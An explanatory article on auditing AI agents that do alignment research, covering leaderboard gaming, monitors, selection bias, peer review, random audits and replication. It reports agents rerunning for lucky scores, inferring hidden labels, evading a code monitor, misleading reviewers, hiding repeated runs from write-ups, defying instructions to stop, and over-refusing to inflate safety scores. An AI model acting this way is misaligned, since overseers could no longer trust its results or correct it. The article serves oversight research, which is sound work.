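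In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. This method depended on the strong model's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

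The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

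### Shortcuts, lucky seeds and leaked labels

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. In the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often right. They also ran the code against tests to see whether it was correct. These tricks raise the PGR without showing anything about how to learn from a weak supervisor.

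Other agents relied on luck by training the same method with many random seeds, keeping the model with the best score and using it to train the next one. Agents also inferred hidden labels from the scores. When a question had two possible answers, they could change their prediction and tell from the change in score which answer was right. They did this for the few questions they were least sure about.

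The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

Testing on somewhat different data did not always expose the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues reserved harder mathematics and coding problems for this purpose, but methods that exploited patterns in the data worked on those too, probably because the most common answer to a competition problem can also be the right one. A different kind of task is a better test, because choosing the most common answer, for example, does not help judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

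Limiting the number of submissions helped very little. A limit suppressed the gaming only when it was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, which would leave an honest agent with almost no feedback. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks, since they needed only a few submissions to infer a few labels.

Similar shortcuts turn up in other machine learning research. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve AI methods, limits the size of the models they submit so that they can't raise their scores by enlarging the model instead of improving the method. Removing the limit did not consistently raise average scores, however. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents and found only three with an approach that its reviewers accepted as new. When agents departed from standard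 techniques, they were more likely to have found a loophole in the evaluation than a valid new method. An auditor should therefore look especially closely at a high score from an unusual method, though valid new methods would get the same scrutiny.

### Ten failures and a stricter score

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues tried to make the score harder to game. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents trained small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

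Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closed on them:

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

An agent can't score well on a geometric mean across benchmarks by exploiting a weakness in just one. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is 34%. If the method makes no progress on the third, the ordinary average falls only to 43%, while the geometric mean falls to zero.

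Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. They scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in a document or other data. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change from their best methods on the others was close to zero.

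A model can also look safe by refusing everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that the team rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. In an extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%. The same thing happened in a week-long run on a larger model, where the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 and the best acceptable one got 21.6. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 refused too much. Without a check on harmless requests, the leaderboard would have favoured a much less useful model.

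### Safeguards before and after training

The system froze the short paper that each agent filed before training, and later posted it unchanged beside the result.

A monitoring model then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained on answers from a stronger model, including the agent itself. Otherwise an agent could improve a small model by having it copy Claude, which wouldn't help someone who had no better-aligned model to copy. Another monitor compared the code with the frozen paper and rejected the code if the two differed in any important way. An agent that edited its code after approval had to get it approved again.

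The team kept the test data under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. Agents submitted a trained model rather than a list of predictions, and the evaluator returned only overall scores. This makes it much harder to infer individual labels than in the earlier study, where agents could change one prediction and see how the score changed.

After each run, a monitor reviewed the agents' full logs, including their reasoning. It split each log into chunks and rated each chunk from 1 (legitimate) to 5 (the agent had cheated). Each log received the score of its most suspicious chunk, and a score of 4 or more counted as an attempt to cheat, whether or not it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged log in full to confirm the finding.

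These safeguards cover different problems. The frozen paper prevents an agent from changing its explanation, but not from rerunning an experiment until it gets a good result by chance. The code monitor can catch copied data, but it treats a repeated run as ordinary, approved code. The post-hoc monitor can catch such reruns if the agent reveals their purpose in the log.

### What the monitor caught

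The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Of these, 26 were lucky re-runs, in which an agent repeated the same method to try for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten cases, an agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid the monitor, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases belong to more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the method the team reported.

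The 2.4% counts only what one monitoring system caught, so the true rate could be higher. The same model ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so the agents and the checker may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal it in their reasoning, though future models may not. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

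Lucky re-running is also hard to define. Under the study's rules, an agent is cheating if it repeats a run and writes that it hopes for a better score, but not if it changes the learning rate by 1%, sincerely thinks this might help and submits again. If the change makes no real difference, both agents have simply given themselves another chance to get a higher score by luck.

### A loose check on general ability

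Safety training can damage a model's other abilities, so the evaluator also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the original model's.

That rule is lenient because the tests were short. On a test of 200 questions, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points each way. Two such intervals overlap until the scores are about 11 points apart, so a method could lower a score by up to roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

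The reported methods used up much of this allowance. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but if each run were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The runs were not fully independent, since some used the same original model and so the same baseline score, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

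The agents may not have been exploiting this allowance deliberately. If a search rewards safety and doesn't penalize losses of ability below 11 points, it will tend to select methods that trade some ability for safety. Using 2,000 test questions instead of 200 would make the intervals about a third as wide, so the check would catch drops of about 3.5 points.

### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues chose each winning method as the best of roughly 150. They acknowledge that this selection biases the winner's score upwards, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance.

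Suppose 150 methods are all equally good, and each would close 40% of the gap if someone could measure it perfectly. Real measurements have random error from the choice of test questions, the random seed and so on. If the standard error, the typical size of this random error, is 2 points, most of the scores will fall between 36 and 44. The best will probably be higher than that. When errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected highest score is:

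true score + standard error × z(n)

The value z(n) depends only on the number of tries, and for 150 tries it is about 2.6. The winning score should therefore be about 5 points too high, at about 45 in this example. An agent that submitted the same method 150 times would get the same benefit.

| Number of equally good methods | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 2 points |
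|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The winner's advantage from luck grows quickly over the first few submissions and then very slowly. Cutting the number of submissions from 150 to 50 removes less than one point of the 5-point advantage, and even a limit of ten leaves three points. Limits on submissions would therefore do little to reduce the effect of luck, even if agents never learned to work around them.

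Reducing the noise is more effective. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, the post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* scores each solution by running it 200 times. Averaging 200 independent runs divides the standard error by about 14, so a standard error of 2 points would fall to 0.14. The best score among 150 methods would then be only about 0.4 points too high. This works well for a short program but is less practical when each run takes half an hour. It also doesn't remove errors that every run shares, such as those from an unrepresentative set of test questions.

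A lab can also require a larger improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a contest in which a small language model must reach a prediction error of 3.28. Its checker, which the agents could not change, required an average below 3.27859 over eight runs. The company set these rules because agents in earlier runs had abused their freedom to choose the number of samples. A method whose true error is exactly 3.28 has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing by luck. But if agents submit 150 such methods, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%.

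### What a fresh test fixes

Retesting the winning method on different questions with a new seed removes the winner's advantage, because the luck in its first score does not carry over. The method that scored 45 has an expected score of 40 on the new test, which is its true level. The new score will still have a standard error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Real methods differ in quality, so the winner of a search is usually better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the methods' true scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, and the best of 150 should score about 47.5. On average, half of its lead over the mean comes from quality and half from luck, so a fresh test should give about 43.7, which is still above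 the mean but well below its leaderboard score.

The fresh test works only if nobody uses it to choose a method. If a lab runs the ten leading methods on new questions and reports the highest score, luck will inflate that score, by about 1.5 standard errors on average if the methods are equally good. Chen and colleagues were careful about this. For each failure, they had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. They then used this benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so it was no longer a fresh test of the method they chose. They tested that method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

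The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure in these audits, and also when the team applied them to larger models. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements. The largest improvements are also too big to be explained by luck. The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, and a difference of five points due to luck would matter little for a method that closed 85%. It would matter more for methods at the lower end, or when choosing between two methods near the top of a leaderboard.

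For two failures, the team also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard (lower audit scores are better). On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The difference between the middle method and the winner is within the noise, so the winner may be no better. A method from the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive. On prompt injection, the middle method reduced the audit score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner reduced it to 2.1. Selection for lucky benchmark scores could explain why the winners improved so little on the middle methods, but the audit might also be too coarse to detect a real improvement. With only four methods for each failure, the team could not tell which.

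In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to raise scores on Petri, the audit that had served as a fresh test in the main study, so the result needs confirmation from another test.

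### An uneven comparison with people

The human baseline came from 28 researchers, who proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

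The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they wrote down methods for the team to implement and could not see a score and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on general ability. A researcher who saw a method fail that check might have fixed it with a small change, as the agents could. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, while the team tested each human idea with only three random seeds.

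Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the agents' lead over the human researchers look even larger. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 85% averages the best methods from several agent runs, while the 20% averages all the ideas from six people. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed well over half the gap. Chen and colleagues see the study as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. They say they don't treat the study as a direct comparison.

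### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Summary figures can hide what agents do during a run. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety non-profit, examined three of its own projects in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each project used a small team of Claude agents and a shared leaderboard.

The team checked on the agents by copying a conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what it was trying to do, so the original agent carried on without seeing the questions. A judge model then rated how well the agent's goal matched the researcher's, from 0 to 100.

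One project was to teach a model bundles of made-up associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing item. The scores rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative and started optimizing directly for the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to exploit the noise.

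In another project, agents gathered evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude. An LLM judge scored the post. The agents noticed that the judge's scores varied, so they kept resubmitting the same post in the hope of a higher score, and after about 150 submissions the text had barely changed. The researchers told them to stop and do proper research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model had a similar result. One agent started collecting data from an online forum after a restart cleared its context, but returned to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. Arcadia's team acknowledges that asking for only one side of an argument may have encouraged bad behaviour.

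The remaining project went best. Its agents had to train a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) that would survive further training. Their methods scored near the maximum on the official metric almost immediately. The agents then built their own harder tests and used them to develop a backdoor that lasted. A repeat run with one fewer agent went similarly.

Arcadia's team thinks these agents did better research because they had no score left to raise. This is possible, but there was only one such task, and it may have suited the agents for other reasons. For example, whether a backdoor survives training is a clearer question than how to "write a persuasive post." The repeat run also used the same kind of model, so it adds less support than a run by a different team would. A lab could test the explanation by running the same task with and without a visible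 leaderboard.

An agent that is gaming the metric may lie about it at check-ins, so a record of what it submitted is better evidence. A program could compare each submission's code and settings with those of earlier ones and flag any that differ only in the random seed. In the project on made-up associations, this would probably have caught the ten near-duplicates.

Operators shouldn't assume that telling agents about a fresh test will stop them from re-running experiments to get a lucky score. A commenter on Arcadia's post described a hobby project in which Claude had 20 submissions and was told to optimise for a hidden final test, not the score it could see. Its last 13 submissions still varied only the random seed. This is one person's anecdote, but the behaviour was plainly useless for the stated goal.

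### Selection that the write-up leaves out

Readers can allow for the best-of-many effect only if the write-up includes the number of attempts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the write-up omitted this number. The evaluation, InnovationEval, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to develop a new technique for training language models, and compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

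Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment. Owen and Bye put it at 15% after allowing for slower training and excluding improvements outside the task. Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, and their logs show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

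Such a write-up misleads readers by leaving out the other runs, so every score in it could still pass a provenance check. An auditor should therefore also compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the write-up. Owen and Bye studied general AI research, not alignment, but an agent could just as easily leave failed sycophancy runs out of a report.

### Preregistration for agents

Human researchers face the same temptation. A psychologist might measure a treatment's effect with ten questionnaires and publish only the one that showed an improvement. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly record their hypothesis, main measure and analysis plan before they see the data. They can still explore other measures, but readers can tell which results were planned.

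Chen and colleagues' frozen papers partly guard against metric gaming, because they fix the method and the reasons for it in advance and leave a count of everything the agents proposed. But an ordinary preregistered trial has one main hypothesis, while a team of agents can file 150 frozen papers and promote whichever does best. The winning score will then be too high, even if each paper is an honest prediction.

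A project can avoid this by also registering how it will choose and test the winner. For example, the plan might be to take the top method on the leaderboard after 48 hours, retrain it with five new seeds, run each model once on a benchmark nobody has used, and report the average whatever it is. The agents can then search as widely as they like, because the number people rely on comes from the final test. The plan should also set the largest acceptable loss of general ability, so that nobody can choose this limit after seeing which method won.

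Software can enforce such a plan more strictly than a journal can. A human researcher can look at the data, then write and register the plan as if they hadn't. In Chen and colleagues' system, the evaluator scored only methods whose code had passed the monitors. A lab could go further and put the final benchmark on a machine that accepts one submission per project, after the registered end of the search. An agent with access to other processors could still run secret trials beforehand. Those could help it choose a method, but it couldn't run the final benchmark repeatedly and report the luckiest score.

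## Reviewers, random audits and replication

A fresh test can confirm that a method works, but it doesn't check the rest of the write-up, including the explanation of why the method works. In science, peer reviewers traditionally check this by judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A person or another AI system may review an agent's work, and how many errors either can catch depends heavily on whether they see only the paper or also the files behind it.

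### What the paper alone reveals

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about research that never took place. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics with invented data and results, and three other models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them. To set an acceptance cutoff, the team had the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A cutoff of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. At a cutoff of 6.67, a paper had at least an even chance of being one the human reviewers had accepted.

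The team tried six versions of the paper-writing agent. Depending on the version, 32% to 67% of the invented papers passed the stricter cutoff and 49% to 82% passed the lower one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that these results are based on AI reviewers' scores, not acceptances by a real conference. By those scores, the invented papers did about as well as real submissions, or better.

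At least one of the three reviewers did raise an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the papers, again depending on the version. But these concerns often had little effect on the score. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper a passing score 26% to 52% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in a mix of 50 invented papers and 50 real ones. The most accurate model, o3, flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 67%. The other two models scored between 45% and 56%, and guessing would score 50%.

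The study had no human reviewers, and its AI reviewers are now old. Newer models are much better at finding errors in a text. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most of the twelve had false-alarm rates below 10%.

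The share of errors found varies widely between AI reviewers and also depends on the type of error. Given the same one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. When the astrophysics errors were false statements about cited papers, one system that had to fetch and read those papers found 47%, and no other reviewer found more than 27%. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers with an altered finding, result or conclusion, the best reviewer found 27% of the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts also overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance.

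A reviewer who scores well on planted errors may still miss a well-made fabrication. A careful reader can find a flipped sign in an equation because it contradicts something else in the paper, but an invented ablation with plausible numbers may not contradict anything.

### What reviewers can do with the files

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much logs and code help an AI auditor find faults in the work of two automated research systems. The four faults were choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics and selecting results by their test scores. Half of the cases contained the fault being checked for, which the team had planted in some of them. The auditor was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The gain was largest for training on test data,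 where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites newer figures from the same line of work, 54% and 82%.

At 74% accuracy, the auditor's flags still need further checks before anyone acts on them. With the files, the auditor caught 78% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound cases. Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments produced 1,601 methods, 39 of which involved confirmed cheating. If the auditor did equally well on those methods, it would catch about 31 of the 39 and wrongly flag about 470 others, so only one flag in 16 would be right.

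Reviewers who have the files can also catch some fabrications that automated tracing of numbers misses. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) planted false results in small scientific computing projects. In 49 projects, the report didn't match the result file or the log, and a program that compared them caught all 49. In another 25, the same false number appeared in all three places, and the program caught none. An AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the code flagged 23 of these, usually by working out from the code what the answer should have been. But the projects were short programs with simple outputs, and a model can't work out the result of a long training run from its code.

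Auditors often miss deliberate sabotage even when they have the full record of a project, as Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*.

### When people review agents' papers

In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest human review of agents' work so far. Their system wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper. The system could choose topics beyond the nine starting topics the team suggested, and the most common of these additional topics was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, and had to check the papers' claims against the code, logs and raw results.

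The average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 meant acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged 6. The ratings may be slightly generous because two of the named reviewers also helped build the system.

Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 papers, or 28%. These flags came from 47 reviews, so at least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by only one reviewer. Only 45 of the 140 papers had a single review, and at the average flagging rate, about eight of those would be flagged. Most of the papers with one flag therefore probably had a second reviewer who flagged nothing. This suggests that one human review is a weak check for integrity problems, even with the files available.

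Judgements of quality also vary. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many agent-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

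The same study included a more demanding kind of review, which the team called a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data could detect that its data had changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers.

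They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without trouble, but drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. In the tabular project, the agent tried several signals that might reveal a change in the data. When they failed, it argued that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had already raised many of these objections. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it mixed the serious problems with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether this reviewer could recognise a good paper or would have rejected every paper.

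Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The reviewers' knowledge of the question makes their verdicts more informative than ordinary reviews, but such a review takes an expert days, so a project with hundreds of write-ups can get one for only a few of them.

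### How many outputs to check

If people can check only some of the outputs, choosing them at random lets the auditor estimate how many faults there are in the rest. Suppose that N outputs include F faulty ones, and the auditor checks k of them. The probability that the sample contains no faulty output is:

P(none) = C(N − F, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from N. If 39 of 1,601 outputs are faulty and the auditor samples 120, the probability that the sample contains none of the faulty ones is just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At four hours per output, checking the sample takes 12 working weeks, while checking all 1,601 would take about three years.

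The calculation holds even if many of the faults share a cause, because the auditor chooses outputs at random. But the sample would contain only about three of the 39 faulty outputs on average. A random audit can show that a project has a problem and roughly how large it is, but the auditor will need other methods to find most of the faulty outputs.

The auditor can also learn something from a sample with no faults. If a share p of a large set of outputs is faulty, the probability of finding none in k checks is (1 − p)ᵏ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

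(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/k

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the fault rate the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles.

| Outputs checked, no faults found | Upper bound on fault rate | Bound if reviewers notice half the faults | Review time at four hours each |
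|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 240 hours |
| 120 | 2.5% | 5% | 480 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 1,200 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 4,000 hours |

Confirming a low fault rate therefore requires auditing many outputs. The bound applies only to the set of outputs the auditor sampled from, so the auditor needs a new sample if the operator changes the model or the prompt.

### Checking the results people will use

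Purely random sampling has a serious weakness because it can miss the few outputs that matter far more than the rest. Suppose people plan to use ten of the 1,601 methods to train a new model. A random sample of 120 would include fewer than one of the ten on average and would have a 46% chance of including none. The audit could then find no faults without having checked any of the methods that people rely on.

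The auditor would do better to check all ten and draw the other 110 at random from the remaining 1,591. This hardly weakens the random part of the audit. If all 39 faulty outputs were among the 1,591, the auditor would still have a 94% chance of finding at least one.

Drug regulators face a similar choice when they inspect clinical trials. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration visit some trial sites and compare the reported data with patients' original records. They prioritize sites that matter more to the outcome, such as those that enrolled many patients, and sites with signs of trouble.

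When some outputs are more likely to be in the sample than others, the auditor has to allow for this in estimating the overall fault rate. Suppose two of the ten important methods are faulty, along with three of the 110 others. Each of the 110 represents about 14.5 outputs (1,591 / 110), so the estimated total is:

2 + 3 × 14.5 ≈ 45 faulty outputs, or 2.8%

Dividing the five faults by the 120 checks would give 4.2%, which is too high because the audit oversampled the outputs with the higher fault rate. The auditor should draw the random sample after the agents have submitted their work, so that they can't take more care with the sampled outputs.

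### Estimating what reviewers miss

These calculations depend on an estimate of the share of faults that reviewers miss. Auditors can estimate this by planting known errors, as in the tests of AI reviewers. If an auditor plants 20 errors in a set of write-ups and the reviewer finds 14, the reviewer's detection rate is about 70%. If the same reviewer also finds 28 real faults, there are probably about 28 / 0.7 = 40 real faults in total. With only 20 planted errors, though, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so the total could be anywhere from 32 to 61.

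A larger problem is that the planted errors may be easier to find than the real ones. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set. Some errors in the harder set were deletions, such as removing a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used. Litvak still doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. An auditor of alignment agents could copy faults from earlier runs, such as a baseline's score reported as the new method's. The auditor also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterward.

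Tests of this kind usually also include clean items to measure false alarms, but some of those items may contain unnoticed defects. In Dong's study, the AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly correct projects, and eight of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Someone should therefore read the flags before counting them as false alarms.

Comparing two independent reviewers avoids the need to plant anything. Suppose Ana finds 40 faults, Ben finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. Ben found 24 of Ana's 40, or 60%. If he finds 60% of all faults, his 30 imply a total of 50. In general:

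estimated total = (Ana's faults × Ben's faults) / shared faults = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different faults, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The formula assumes that a fault Ana finds is no easier for Ben to find than any other. This is rarely true, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 more faults that neither reviewer can recognise. The true total is then 70, but the counts of 40, 30 and 24 stay the same, so the estimate is still 50.

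Dong's tests on scientific data tables show the effect in a case where the true total is known. Of 140 faulty tables, a rule-based program flagged 92 and an AI auditor flagged 65, with 45 in common. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133. That total is only slightly too low, but it implies that the two checkers missed 21 faulty tables, when they actually missed 28. Two copies of one model would probably share more blind spots than a program and a language model, which work very differently.

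Even reviewers from different companies can have the same blind spot. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. An agent that leaves failed runs out of its write-up makes the same kind of error. The auditor should use reviewers that differ as much as possible, include at least one person, and treat the estimated total number of faults as a minimum. However, the estimate can be too high if the reviewers look for different kinds of faults and so rarely find the same ones, or if some of the faults they report aren't real.

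### Rerunning, rebuilding and retesting

Reviewers judge whether a result is believable, while replication tests whether it happens again. Replication has three main levels, and each rules out more than the one before.

| Level | What a success largely rules out | What can still be wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code | Invented or miscopied results | Bugs, gamed metrics, false explanations | Processor time |
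| Rebuild the method from its description | A result that depends on a bug or an unreported detail in the code | A method that works only on one benchmark | Programming and processor time |
| Test on new data or models | A result that depends on the original test or model | A new test that also fails to measure what people care about | New tests, and often larger models |

Rerunning takes little enough compute to do for every output. At half an hour of training each, repeating all 1,601 of Chen and colleagues' methods would take about 800 processor-hours, plus time for scoring. The rerun should use the original random seed to check that the reported number came from this code, and several new seeds to show how much of the score was luck.

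A successful rerun is weak evidence that a study's conclusions are right. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code behind five agent-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers every time, but found serious problems in the interpretation. In one project, the agent had planned a control test with scrambled data, which produced changes as large as the real data did. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claims in such a case, but the draft's abstract presented the effect without the qualification.

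In a rebuild, someone reimplements the work from its written description without seeing the code. An agent doing this should preferably run on a different model from the original agent, since the same model might fill gaps in the description with the same unstated assumptions. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret than a successful one because the result may be false, the description may leave out a step, or the replicator may have made a mistake. A person therefore has to compare the two programs before anyone rejects the result.

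AI agents are becoming useful for replication. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that they can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago. The agents in that study handled the engineering well, and their worst mistakes were in judging what the results meant. This makes them better suited to rerunning and rebuilding experiments than to deciding what a failed replication implies.

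Testing a method on new data and models provides the strongest evidence, but a failure there may only mean that the method has limits. The best method from Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, did only about half as well on coding as on chat preferences. This gap doesn't make the original score false, but it would matter a great deal to anyone planning to use the method on code. People who want to use an alignment method on a more powerful model should therefore test it on several kinds of task and on models of increasing size. A project can't do this for 1,601 methods, but it can for the few that people intend to use.

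## Combining many results into one safety judgement

If every result that a laboratory plans to use passes these checks, someone still has to decide whether the results together show that a new AI system is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this decision could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

### What the research has to produce

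In their account, the end product is an overall safety assessment, which combines many research results into an estimate of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. They focus on scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or just one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated, so that about 2% of the systems given a 2% chance of scheming really are scheming. The estimated risk also has to be low before anyone deploys the system.

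In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, today's agents help assess the next model, and if that model passes, it helps assess its own successor. Small risks add up over generations. If each generation had an independent 2.5% chance of scheming, the chance that at least one of ten was scheming would be about 22%. A scheming model could sabotage the research on every later one.

### Why people can't easily check the assessment

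The safety assessment depends on at least two fuzzy tasks: judging how much tests on weaker models and other indirect measurements reveal about a powerful model, and judging how far the results depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on both.

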